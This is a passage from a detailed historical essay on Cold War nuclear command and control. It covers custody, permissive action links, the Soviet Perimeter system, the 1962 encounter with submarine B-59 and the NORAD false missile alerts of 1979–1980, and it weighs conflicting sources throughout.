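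The Soviet government announced the K-219 accident within days, though it had kept the R-16 explosion secret for 29 years. The country was still a one-party state, but its new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had promised more openness. An accident so close to the American coast would have been hard to hide anyway.

There is too little evidence to compare how the two countries handled accidents with armed missiles. For the 1967 explosions, the public record does not show what, if anything, the crews did wrong, who gave the orders, whom the military punished or what happened to the warheads. More generally, Podvig says it is unknown whether the Soviet nuclear forces learned from their accidents.

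## Who could fire a nuclear weapon: custody, locks and submarine B-59

In the accidents described so far, the people nearest the weapon were trying to keep it from exploding. In unauthorised use, whoever fires the weapon wants it to work, and a strong link opens for anyone who can send the right signal. To guard against this, a government can keep warheads away from the troops who would fire them, lock the weapons, or require several people to act together. These measures also slow a legitimate launch, so American and Soviet officers argued about them for decades.

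### American custody and predelegation

Civilian custody of American nuclear weapons soon became partly nominal. Schlosser reports in *Command and Control* that by 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission had eleven employees at a storage site in Killeen, Texas, where the military had 500, including all the guards. In February 1959 the armed forces gained custody of every hydrogen bomb stored at their bases, and President Johnson gave them the rest of the stockpile in 1967.

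Custody of nuclear weapons did not give the military permission to fire them. Eisenhower granted some permission separately, because a surprise attack on Washington could kill the president before he gave an order. In December 1956 he allowed the military to use nuclear weapons in air defence. Three years later he agreed that senior commanders could decide for themselves whether to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach him.

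This arrangement, called predelegation, gives an enemy less reason to attack the leadership, but it makes a broken telephone line dangerous. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned the new president, John F. Kennedy, that a commander facing a large Soviet attack could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he couldn't reach Kennedy. Kennedy left the instructions in force.

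### The two-person rule and coded locks

The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls. Each person must know enough about the task to notice if the other does something wrong. The rule works well against one disturbed or disloyal officer, but less well when both people make the same mistake, such as believing a false order that looks genuine. It offers little protection if a hostile force overruns the site.

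Seizure was a concern in Europe, where the United States had placed thousands of weapons with NATO allies, sometimes under very light American guard. In response, Sandia developed the permissive action link (PAL), a coded switch that interrupts the arming circuit so that a thief cannot arm the weapon without the code. Later versions also shut down after a limited number of wrong attempts. If the code had six digits and the PAL allowed ten attempts, a thief would have a one in 100,000 chance of guessing it.

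Kennedy ordered PALs for the weapons in Europe in June 1962, over the objections of the armed services. Jack Howard of Sandia recalled that when he demonstrated a prototype, the military called it "an interesting solution" to a problem they did not have. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness". The chiefs had some reason to worry, since the batteries in early PALs tended to run down without warning, making the weapon impossible to unlock.

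### The dispute over the Minuteman codes

The Minuteman became the main American land-based missile. To launch, the two officers in each underground launch centre had to turn two keys at the same moment, on panels too far apart for one person to reach both, and a crew in another centre normally had to do the same. The Air Force later added a lock that was supposed to block a launch until the crews received a code from higher command.

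Blair, who had served in a Minuteman crew in the early 1970s, wrote in 2004 that SAC had set these locks to eight zeros. He said that his checklist told crews to make sure nobody had dialled in any other digit, and that the locks came into real use only in 1977. McNamara, who believed he had arranged for working locks as Secretary of Defense, was outraged when Blair told him. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman.

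Blair's account is credible because he had checked the panel himself, though he wrote it some thirty years later. If he was right, the all-zero code removed the only barrier that would have stopped several officers from launching together, and the civilian who ordered the safeguard did not know it was off. A single officer still could not have started a war, because a launch took at least two crews.

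### The Soviet chain of command

Podvig thinks that while the Soviet weapons industry still stored the warheads, releasing them would have taken a coordinated decision by political and military leaders. After the 12th GUMO took over, a unit that received an order to use its weapons would have compared the code in the order with one it already held. The code only showed that the order was genuine and did not unlock the weapons, because Soviet weapons had no equivalent of a PAL until much later.

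Storage became less of a safeguard once crews had armed missiles in their silos, and Soviet engineers then built a technical barrier into the command system. Podvig's description of it draws heavily on *C3* (2003), a book by Valery Yarynich, who had worked on nuclear command as an officer of the Strategic Rocket Forces. In its mature form, the procedure went roughly like this:

1. In peacetime the missile systems were physically unable to carry out a launch order.
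2. If the warning system reported an attack, the duty officer at the General Staff's command centre used a secure network called Kavkaz to connect the leaders in a conference call.
3. If the leaders agreed, they used portable terminals called Cheget, the Soviet "nuclear suitcases", to send a preliminary command. This opened the channels through which a launch order could pass, but launched nothing.
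4. The General Staff waited for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. The leaders could then order a launch, or decide not to.

(Yarynich uses different terms. What Podvig calls the preliminary command combines two steps that Yarynich calls the permission and the direct command.)

The call probably had to include the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, though Podvig says there is no reliable information on exactly who had to take part. The Soviet rule seems to have been stricter than the American one, since a US president needed nobody's agreement.

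Soviet planners had practical reasons to wait for explosions. In the 1970s American missiles were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, so the planners expected many of their own missiles to survive. Soviet radars were also all on or near home territory and would have detected an attack too late to leave much time for a decision. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing to launch while an attack was under way, but the procedure still relied on detecting explosions. Without real explosions, a false alarm such as the one in September 1983 could therefore have led at most to a preliminary command.

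Podvig notes that leaders could send the preliminary command fairly readily because it was not a launch order. That eased the pressure on them to decide at once. But it also meant they might remove the main physical barrier during a severe crisis, when an unauthorised or mistaken launch was most likely.

A technical fault in the mid-1970s provides rare evidence of how Soviet officers treated orders. It sent the command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces an automatic order to go on combat alert, but only one of about thirty centres obeyed. The others recognised the order as a mistake and ignored it. The same scepticism could have been a serious weakness in a war, because officers might also have ignored a genuine order.

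### What Perimeter automated

An attack that killed the leaders could have prevented anyone from giving a launch order. Perimeter was a backup system meant to get around this. It used special missiles that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. In flight, they would broadcast the launch order directly to the silos, bypassing every headquarters in between. Transmission was therefore automatic, but that does not mean a machine made the decision to launch.

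A reserve command post could order the launch only if the leaders had sent the preliminary command, the post had confirmed nuclear explosions, and it had lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's main command centre. Podvig says it is unknown how much freedom the post's officers would then have had.

The system's popular name, the Dead Hand, refers to a version in which the post would have launched without any human decision. Soviet officials discussed something close to this in the 1980s. They considered turning it on during high tension and telling the United States, so that killing the Soviet leaders would gain nothing. The documents Podvig cites show that the idea lacked support at the top and that the system never worked this way, so someone in the chain would still have had to judge the situation.

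Perimeter solved much the same problem as Eisenhower's predelegation. Eisenhower's commanders held their authority all the time, while the Soviet reserve post received it only after the leaders sent the preliminary command in a crisis. The Soviet arrangement was safer on an ordinary day, but it depended on the leaders having time to send that command before they died.

### Why the navies were exceptions

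Most of these safeguards depended on someone else guarding the stored weapons or on a code sent by radio, and a submarine on patrol could rely on neither. The US Navy did not put PALs on its submarine missiles at any point in the Cold War, arguing that an attack might block the codes and that several members of the crew had to cooperate in any launch. The Soviet Navy took custody of its warheads once they were aboard ship, and in 1962 those warheads had no locks.

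Radio contact was also poor. A diesel submarine had to come close to the surface and raise an antenna to hear from Moscow. Viktor Mikhailov, a junior navigation officer on B-59, recalled that his boat had to do this at least once a day, during daylight in its patrol area, when American aircraft could see it best. His recollections appear in Komarov (2022), *Подводники в Карибском кризисе* ("Submariners in the Caribbean Crisis"), a detailed Russian history of the deployment.

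### Four submarines and their orders

The Soviet submarines B-59, B-4, B-36 and B-130 left the Kola Bay, near Murmansk, on 1 October 1962 for the Cuban port of Mariel, where the Soviet Union planned a submarine base. Each carried 22 torpedoes, one of them nuclear. The nuclear torpedo's yield is uncertain. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) gives 15 kilotons, about the same as the Hiroshima bomb, while Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Folly* (2021), an excerpt from a book by the historian Serhii Plokhy, gives 10. Either could have destroyed a warship and endangered those around it. The US Navy did not know that the submarines had nuclear weapons.

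The evidence conflicts on what the captains were allowed to do. According to the National Security Archive (2012), they had spoken instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if the Americans attacked and holed the submarine. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, who sailed on B-59, quoted a written order that covered only conventional weapons. It allowed captains to fire them on the navy commander's order or in reply to an armed attack.

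Nikolai Shumkov, the captain of B-130, said in 2002 that only the defence minister could authorise a nuclear torpedo, and that even a conventional one required the navy commander's authorisation. His second claim contradicts the order that Arkhipov quoted. Shumkov also said that nothing like preparing a nuclear weapon happened on any of the boats. But Burr and Blanton, citing the naval writer Peter Huchthausen, describe him ordering his crew to prepare the tube with the nuclear torpedo, apparently to impress the political officer. The officer responsible for the weapon warned him that they could not arm it without permission from headquarters, and Shumkov later told his subordinates that he had never meant to fire it.

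Another submarine, B-75, had wider permission. It carried two nuclear torpedoes and, according to Burr and Blanton, had instructions to defend Soviet transport ships "with any weapons" if they were attacked. Moscow recalled it after Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba. If that account of its orders is right, the Soviet leadership had delegated some authority to use nuclear weapons in advance, whatever the rules on the other submarines were.

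### The hunt for B-59

To make the encounter safer, the US Navy had issued a notice on 24 October that its ships would drop four or five "harmless explosive sound signals" to tell a submarine to surface and head east. The signals were practice depth charges the size of hand grenades. The State Department sent the notice to Moscow. The captains later said they had never received it, but Peace News states that it reached B-59. The submarine headed east when it surfaced, though Komarov allows that this may have been a coincidence.

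The charges seemed dangerous to the men on board B-59. Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intelligence group, said it was like sitting in a metal barrel that someone was "constantly blasting with a sledgehammer". The batteries were almost flat, the temperature in the compartments had reached 45–50°C, and men were fainting from heat and bad air. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, had taken command shortly before the boat sailed and hardly knew his crew.

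American sailors recorded the encounter in their ships' deck logs. Komarov reconstructs the events of 27 October from them, in local time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:15 | The destroyer Murray detects B-59 by sonar |
| 16:59 | The destroyer Beale drops five practice depth charges |
| By 17:33 | Two other destroyers have also dropped charges, for a total of at least 15 |
| 20:24–20:52 | B-59 surfaces in darkness (the recorded times differ) |
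| 20:52 | An aircraft begins flying over with lights to photograph it |
| 22:30–23:03 | The destroyer Cony comes within 100 yards |

Some Soviet witnesses remembered surfacing in the early hours of 28 October, possibly because it was then about four in the morning in Moscow. B-59 stayed on the surface for almost two days, charging its batteries, then dived without warning and escaped.

The logs are the best evidence of when events happened and what the American ships did. What happened inside the submarine is known only from men who spoke or wrote about it more than thirty years later.

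### What the witnesses said

The most famous version is Orlov's, which he first told to the Russian journalist Alexander Mozgovoi. In *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, the crew have endured the pursuit for about four hours when an unusually strong explosion hits the boat. Savitsky, who has failed to reach Moscow, summons the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo and orders him to make it ready. "Maybe the war has already started up there," he shouts. He then consults Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, calms down and decides to surface.

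Arkhipov gave his only known public account at a Moscow conference in October 1997, the year before he died. He was angry about a newspaper article that Mozgovoi had based on Orlov's story. In *Vice-Admiral Vasili Arkhipov Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1997), he describes aircraft sweeping 20 to 30 metres above the submarine after it surfaced, with searchlights on and cannon firing. He says a captain might instinctively have ordered an emergency dive, and that once the boat was underwater nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been aiming at it. But he says Savitsky was too dazzled to give any order, and by the time he could see again the shots were clearly missing. Arkhipov does not mention the nuclear torpedo or anything he did himself.

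Anatoly Leonenko, who headed B-59's torpedo department, describes two separate orders in the memoir that Komarov quotes. While the boat was still submerged, Savitsky sent him to prepare the stern tubes, which held conventional homing torpedoes for self-defence. A petty officer objected that this meant war and that they had fiancées waiting at home. Leonenko swore at the men until they obeyed.

Then B-59 surfaced and the aircraft came in. Savitsky shouted for an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare tubes 1 and 2. Tube 1 held the nuclear torpedo. Savitsky could not get down because a signalman carrying a searchlight was stuck in the hatch. Arkhipov noticed an American ship signalling with a lamp and cancelled the dive.

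Ryurik Ketov, the captain of B-4, told much the same story in a 2012 interview with the historian Svetlana Savranskaya, which the National Security Archive (2022) summarises. He added that Savitsky believed war had begun. But Ketov was on another submarine, so he was repeating what others had told him.

| Witness | Where he was | Savitsky's order | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlov | Aboard B-59 | Make the nuclear torpedo ready | Before surfacing |
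| Arkhipov | On the bridge | None, because he was dazzled | – |
| Leonenko | Aboard B-59 | Prepare conventional stern torpedoes | Before surfacing |
| Leonenko | Aboard B-59 | Dive, and prepare tubes 1 and 2 | On the surface |
| Ketov | Aboard B-4 | Dive, and prepare the nuclear torpedo | On the surface |

The witnesses agree that the crew was exhausted and the batteries were flat, and none says that anyone fired a torpedo. The Soviet and American accounts agree that aircraft made alarming low passes after B-59 surfaced, but disagree about whether the planes were shooting. Gary Slaughter, a signaller on the Cony, remembered an aircraft dropping incendiary devices to set off its cameras, according to Plokhy's book as quoted in Peace News. Men who had just come up from a dark submarine could easily have mistaken these for gunfire.

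### Was the order given underwater?

Peace News, relying on Plokhy, writes that Orlov, Leonenko and Mikhailov all remembered a nuclear order being given while B-59 was submerged. Leonenko's own account does not support this, since he describes preparing conventional torpedoes underwater. The passages Komarov quotes from Mikhailov describe the heat, the pursuit and the searchlights, but no nuclear order at any point. The National Security Archive, however, lists Mikhailov among those who confirm one.

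The deck logs also fit Orlov's version only partly. The four hours of pursuit he describes match the time between the first sonar contact and the surfacing. But Komarov finds no destroyer dropping charges after 17:33, almost three hours before B-59 surfaced, so the source of the final, stronger explosion is unclear. It might have been a practice charge from an American helicopter, since helicopters also dropped them that day.

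An order on the surface is therefore more likely. Leonenko was aboard and responsible for the torpedoes. Ketov's version agrees with his, though Ketov may have heard it from the same people. Orlov could have merged two events, the preparation of the stern tubes and the shout about tube 1. Shumkov argued that a junior intelligence officer like Orlov would not have been close enough to hear the captain and Arkhipov. According to Burr and Blanton, other submarine commanders did not believe that Savitsky would have given such an order at all. But they had the navy's reputation to protect, and Savitsky had died before Mozgovoi started his book, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Book reveals harrowing moments in missile crisis*.

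Komarov dismisses the story of a cancelled nuclear launch as fake, but accepts that Savitsky may have shouted for tubes 1 and 2 in the heat of the moment. He doubts that any document will ever confirm it, because crews eventually destroyed their rough pencil logs and no captain would have let a breach of the nuclear rules into the fair copy.

### Did the torpedo officer receive it?

In Orlov's version, Savitsky gave the order to the torpedo officer in person. The National Security Archive says the order never reached him. Leonenko's account falls between the two. He had returned to the control room before the boat surfaced and may well have heard Savitsky shout. But the order was meant for the men in the bow compartment, and Arkhipov cancelled the dive before anyone there is known to have acted on the order.

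Before the weapon could explode, Savitsky would still have had to get through the hatch, the boat would have had to dive, and the crew would have had to prepare the torpedo, choose a target and fire. At any of these points, someone could have refused or Savitsky could have reconsidered. But all of these obstacles were human or procedural. If B-130's rules also applied on B-59, the officer looking after the nuclear torpedo should have objected that headquarters had not given permission.

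### Did three officers have to agree?

Many retellings say that Savitsky, Maslennikov and Arkhipov all had to consent to firing, and that Arkhipov alone refused. This account comes from a 2002 conference in Havana. *40 Years After Missile Crisis, Players Swap Stories in Cuba*, a Washington Post report, cites Orlov as saying that the submarine could fire with the approval of three officers and that two wanted to. Thomas Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, told the reporter that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world".

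Orlov's written recollections contain no such rule and no vote. In them, Savitsky consults the other two and makes the decision himself. Shumkov described a different procedure again, in which the political officer rechecked a decoded message from Moscow but nobody aboard could authorise a nuclear shot. The three-officer rule thus rests on a press report of one man's remarks, and there is no good reason to treat it as established. Arkhipov could have overruled Savitsky without it. The two had the same rank, but Arkhipov was the brigade's chief of staff. (Peace News calls him the commander of all four submarines, which he was not.)

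### The missing report

In December 1962 the submarine commanders drafted a report for a debriefing in Moscow. They described the strength and aggression of the American forces and wrote that a torpedo had been fired at B-36 and missed, but they did not mention any incident on B-59. The National Security Archive obtained the draft from Ketov and thinks Arkhipov probably wrote it. The Archive concludes that the commanders meant to keep the B-59 episode secret.

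That is plausible, since a captain who had prepared to use a nuclear weapon without orders could expect severe punishment. But there would also be silence if nothing had happened. The draft is better evidence of a weakness in the Soviet system: Moscow depended on commanders to report their own breaches of nuclear discipline, which they had strong reason to hide.

### How dangerous was it?

Savranskaya concludes in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* (2005) that unreliable communications and failing equipment might have led commanders to contemplate using nuclear weapons more than once. Orlov told her that an accident worried him more than a deliberate launch. Joseph Bouchard, an American naval officer who studied the crisis, agreed, and pointed out that a Soviet destroyer and an American frigate had each fired a torpedo by accident after the crisis.

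A nuclear explosion among the destroyers would probably have brought a nuclear reply at sea. Carl Seiberlich, a retired American admiral, told Burr that it would have. American aircraft carriers had nuclear depth charges aboard, and Komarov complains, with some justice, that historians have asked far less about who could have released those. He also points out that the destroyers went to their highest level of anti-submarine readiness while dropping the practice charges. He takes this to mean that the American captains knew they might provoke an attack.

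Earlier that day, Soviet air defence troops in Cuba had shot down an American U-2 spy plane without an order from Moscow, killing its pilot. This breach of control is much better documented than anything Savitsky said. Some of Kennedy's military advisers wanted to attack Cuba in response to the shootdown.

### American lapses in the same crisis

Sagan found that American commanders had also weakened controls that week. On 22 October the Air Force began sending 161 nuclear-armed interceptors, many of them single-seat fighters, to scattered airfields so that a surprise attack could not destroy them together. The two-person rule could not apply once a single-seat fighter was in the air, and its nuclear weapons had no coded locks, so the pilot alone could have fired them, on purpose or by mistake.

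On the night of 25 October, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring error in the alarm system set off the signal for interceptors to take off. The pilots believed war had started. An officer stopped them by driving towards the runway flashing his lights.

On 27 October, the day of the B-59 incident, an American U-2 on a flight to the North Pole strayed over the Soviet Far East. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. The US Air Force sent F-102s from Alaska to bring it home, and because of the alert they were carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles. If the fighters had met, each American pilot would have been physically able to fire a nuclear weapon at a Soviet aircraft without asking anyone. The U-2 left Soviet airspace before the fighters could meet.

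The improvised launch arrangements at Malmstrom involved much larger weapons. The Air Force was hurrying to put its first Minuteman missiles on alert, but only one launch centre was ready, so officers and contractors rigged the equipment to work without a second crew. They wanted the missiles to be usable in a crisis, and nobody has suggested that they intended to fire without orders, but the change gave a few men in one room the ability to start a nuclear war.

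The American cases are better documented than B-59 because Sagan could read the military's records, though at Malmstrom someone had altered the evidence. They also lasted longer. Pilots had sole control of nuclear weapons for weeks on their commanders' instructions, while Savitsky's order, if he gave it, stood for perhaps a minute.

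## False attack warnings at NORAD, 1979–1980

In 1962 a wiring error at one Wisconsin airfield made a few pilots think that war had begun. By the late 1970s NORAD's computers sent attack warnings to command posts across the country, so one error could show nonexistent missiles on several screens at once. This happened four times between November 1979 and June 1980, and in three of those cases the armed forces began to react.

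### Two kinds of evidence, four command posts

The United States relied on two independent kinds of evidence to detect a missile attack. Satellites sensed the heat of a missile's engine, and ground radars then tracked the missile. Another heat source might cause a false satellite detection, and space debris might cause a false radar detection, but neither was likely to cause both.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes four command posts that received the data: NORAD's in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado; SAC's in Nebraska; the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon; and its alternate in Maryland. The satellites and the main radars watching for submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to all four. The other sensors reported only to NORAD, which analysed their data and passed on the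 results. An officer at SAC could therefore check NORAD's account of a submarine attack against data received directly from the sensors.

If the data were ambiguous or alarming, the command posts held a conference by telephone. There were three levels:

| Conference | Who took part | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers | 1,544 routine ones in 1979, plus 78 for possible threats |
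| Threat assessment | More senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Four in 1979 and 1980 |
| Missile attack | All senior leaders, including the president | Never |

In the first half of 1980 there were another 2,159 routine display conferences and 69 for possible threats. Over the eighteen months, duty officers had to evaluate a possible attack on North America about twice a week. President Jimmy Carter is known to have joined only one missile attack conference, a simulation in October 1977 described by the National Security Archive (2024).

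Threat assessment conferences predated 1979. A radar's computer error caused one in June 1978, already the third that year, according to *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978). Colonel William Odom was the military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, and the Pentagon included him in these calls.

Two of the four conferences in 1979 and 1980 began with real objects. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, Odom learned by phone that a West Coast radar had detected a submarine-launched missile, due to land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. NORAD kept repeating that it had high confidence in the system. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, called the episode "a very chilling experience" and wrote that the duty officer should technically have brought in Brzezinski and the Secretary of Defense, Harold Brown. The officer held back because no second radar confirmed the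 track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

In March 1980, the Soviet military fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, during a training exercise. NORAD first calculated that one of them might land in an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon (Odom 1980, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*).

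In the other two cases, on 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980, there was nothing in the sky at all.

### 9 November 1979

NORAD was testing software on the same computer system that it used to watch for missiles. On 9 November 1979, data simulating a massive Soviet attack got into the live system, and the attack appeared on displays at all four command posts. The National Security Archive puts the number of simulated missiles at 1,400.

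Brown explained the alarm to Carter in a secret memo, included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, and its staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false. Within sixty seconds, however, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the sensors' direct feeds did not match the display. The satellites were working normally but showed no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles. NORAD's own staff began to see the inconsistencies after about a minute.

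The Pentagon had meanwhile convened a threat assessment conference, which concluded less than six minutes after the first alarm that the attack was not real. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says the test data ran for three minutes and NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that no attack was under way. The two accounts are compatible if the officers on the call reached their conclusion before NORAD issued its formal assessment.

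By then ten fighters had taken off. So had the president's airborne command post, a Boeing 747 kept near Washington, without the president.

Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces reacted. Brown told Carter that none had gone on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Brown had a reason to reassure the president, but he was writing privately and within two weeks of the event. Later writers may have confused this alarm with the one in June 1980, when bomber crews certainly did go to their planes. *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, by Smith, a Space Force public affairs writer, also says that the command centres notified the president. That is probably wrong, because Hart asked NORAD that December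 why nobody had told Carter or Brown.

NORAD's investigators could not reproduce the failure after three months of tests. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request was turned down for lack of funds, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

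### 3 June 1980

The next fault first appeared on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the alternate command centre in Maryland briefly showed 9,000. Nobody raised an alert, but NORAD began looking for the cause.

At about 2.26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, false indications of missiles reappeared and lasted longer. The sequence below combines Hart and Goldwater's account with another memo from Brown to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), and a NORAD chronology, Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980).

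| Minutes after the first display | What appeared | What officers did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | SAC: 2 submarine missiles, quickly rising to 200 | SAC calls NORAD, which has no sign of any launch |
| 2 | – | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| Soon after | SAC: display clears | Crews shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 6 | SAC: 2,020 ICBMs | – |
| 12 | Pentagon: 200 submarine missiles | – |
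| 14 | Pentagon: soon also 220 ICBMs, all listed as having already landed | Pentagon convenes a missile display conference, and NORAD calls the data false |
| 24 | – | Pentagon upgrades it to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | – | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 32 | – | Pentagon ends the conference |
| 33 | – | SAC ends its alert |

NORAD's own screen never showed any missiles. Officers at all the command posts suspected an error within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and the attack shown differed from post to post.

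The president's airborne command post taxied into position for take-off but stayed on the ground, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off and stayed in the air for several hours. Accounts disagree on whether it left just before or just after NORAD's commander confirmed that there was no threat.

### 6 June 1980

NORAD's engineers restored the computers to their 3 June configuration, hoping to reproduce the error, and installed software that was supposed to catch it. The error returned on the afternoon of 6 June, and the new software did not stop it.

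This time SAC's display showed 2,000 ICBMs. Within seconds the Pentagon's display showed 6 missiles and the alternate command centre's showed 2,020. Two minutes later, SAC again sent its crews to start their engines and the Pentagon convened a missile display conference. NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the data, and the conference ended four minutes after the first display. False numbers kept appearing for another ten minutes. SAC stood its crews down after seventeen minutes.

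*Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo Odom wrote that day, confirms that the alarm did not reach the level of a threat assessment conference. But *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit by Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO), counts the alarm as one, which would make five such conferences instead of four. Odom's memo is the better evidence on this point.

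### How a chip produced an attack

NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. Investigators concluded that a failed 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared the messages was randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. A line check sent with 000 missiles could arrive showing 002 or 200.

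This explains most of the figures, though not obviously the 9,000 missiles of 28 May. Brown also told Carter in July that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests.

The system's design made this failure much more serious. Line checks unnecessarily resembled attack warnings, and the software did not adequately check that an outgoing message matched the data NORAD had put into it. NORAD's staff also couldn't see what they were sending, because their own display received its data by another route. When SAC called to ask about the 200 missiles NORAD appeared to be reporting, the staff there didn't know what SAC was referring to.

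SAC's orders made things worse by requiring its duty officer to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of an attack, even one that the sensors contradicted. The rule existed because a submarine's missiles might leave only a few minutes to get the bombers off the ground, but it allowed SAC to act without consulting its second source of information.

### When was the 3 a.m. call?

The best-known story about these alarms comes from the 1996 memoir of Robert Gates, who had worked on Carter's National Security Council staff and later ran the CIA. In it, Odom wakes Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that the Soviet Union has launched about 250 missiles. Brzezinski tells him to make sure SAC is launching its planes. Odom calls again to say the number is 2,200. Brzezinski lets his wife sleep, because he expects everyone to be dead in half an hour. He is a minute away from calling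 Carter when Odom reports that other warning systems show nothing.

Documents that the National Security Archive released in 2020 suggest that the call came in June 1980. They include Odom's comment on the conference of 3 June: "I monitored the call last night – eerie." Writers usually date the call to 9 November 1979, because Gates says that the cause was an exercise tape, but that alarm began at about 8.50 a.m. in Colorado, when it was nearly 11 a.m. in Washington.

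The June alarm fits the story better in other ways. It began shortly before 3 a.m., SAC's crews were starting their engines, and a number like 2,200 looks more like an error from the faulty chip than part of a planned exercise. But no recorded display shows exactly 250 or 2,200 missiles, and the tape was part of the November alarm. Gates was retelling what Brzezinski had told him, and one of them probably merged the two alarms.

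The date of Brzezinski's call also matters for judging the honesty of officials who told The New York Times in November that the warning had not been urgent enough to notify top government officials. If the call came in June, their statement may have been true.

### How close was it?

Hart and Goldwater said the United States had "in no way" been close to starting a nuclear war during the June alarms. They said people had correctly evaluated the false data and prevented any irreversible action. They also defended SAC's decision to start the bombers' engines, which protected the aircraft from a surprise attack but did not send them towards the Soviet Union. Senior civilian and military leaders would have had to take many more steps before that could happen.

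The senators were right that war was not close. Nobody convened a missile attack conference, and no officer with access to the sensor data is known to have believed for more than a few minutes that an attack was under way.

The chronology is harder to defend as a success. NORAD told SAC almost at once that it saw no launches, yet the alert on 3 June lasted 33 minutes, longer than an ICBM would have needed to arrive. Hart and Goldwater write that the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference "as a way of terminating the incident", to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference automatically triggered preparations for war, including the takeoff of the Pacific command post. The officers seem to have had no simpler procedure for agreeing that the equipment was faulty. On 6 June SAC sounded the alarm again, even though everyone had learned on 3 June that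 these displays could be wrong, and it kept its crews on alert for 13 minutes after the conference ended.

Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had decided that the data were wrong. They worried that if a real attack had followed the stray numbers, officers busy looking for a computer fault might not have recognised it. Brown shared this concern and told Carter that repeated false alarms must not cause anyone to ignore a real one. This is the always/never dilemma applied to warning, because any rule that makes officers quicker to dismiss a false warning could also make them quicker to dismiss a real one.

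Sagan argued that officers might have launched the bombers, or done worse, if the false data had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Such a coincidence was plausible, since the launches from the Kuril Islands came less than three months before the chip failed. During a test, the sensors would have detected real missiles, and officers would have lost their best reason for doubting the display.

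After Soviet leaders read about the November alarm, or possibly detected it themselves, Leonid Brezhnev sent Carter a message calling it "fraught with a tremendous danger". The American reply called the message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the reply was insulting. He wrote privately that false alerts were not rare and that officials' complacency about them disturbed him.

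### What NORAD learned from its test data

The November alarm repeated the mistake behind the Tampa alarm of October 1962, when operators at a radar in Moorestown, New Jersey, confused their test tape with a satellite coming over the horizon. By 1979 NORAD's officers no longer had to wait and see whether anything exploded. They had satellites and more radars to consult, and doubts arose within a minute. In those seventeen years the military had become much better at recognising a false attack, but it was still running simulated attacks on equipment that was supposed to detect real ones. (Soviet officers had a similar mix-up with training data in 1978.)

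After the November alarm, Brown assured Carter that the possibility of a recurrence "has been eliminated", because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without coordination and warning. Less than four months later, test data entered the system as real data on two consecutive days, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March a computer at a new radar on the West Coast classified a simulated missile as a real one. On 6 March an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position, either by mistake or because someone at another station had given the wrong order.

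The new precautions limited the damage. For the second test, the organisers had warned all the participants 72 hours ahead and kept a telephone line open between them. Officers recognised both errors quickly, and no forces reacted. But a week later Hartinger told the Air Force's chief of staff that "stringent safeguards" now ruled out a repeat of the November alarm, even though the system had just confused test data with real data twice.

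The more reliable solution was to move testing off the live system. NORAD opened a separate test centre in September 1980, at a cost of $16 million, and GAO expected it to prevent another alarm like the one in November 1979. NORAD had asked for such a centre before that alarm but did not get it.

The June alarms led to changes that addressed each of the design faults:

- Line checks no longer looked like attack warnings.
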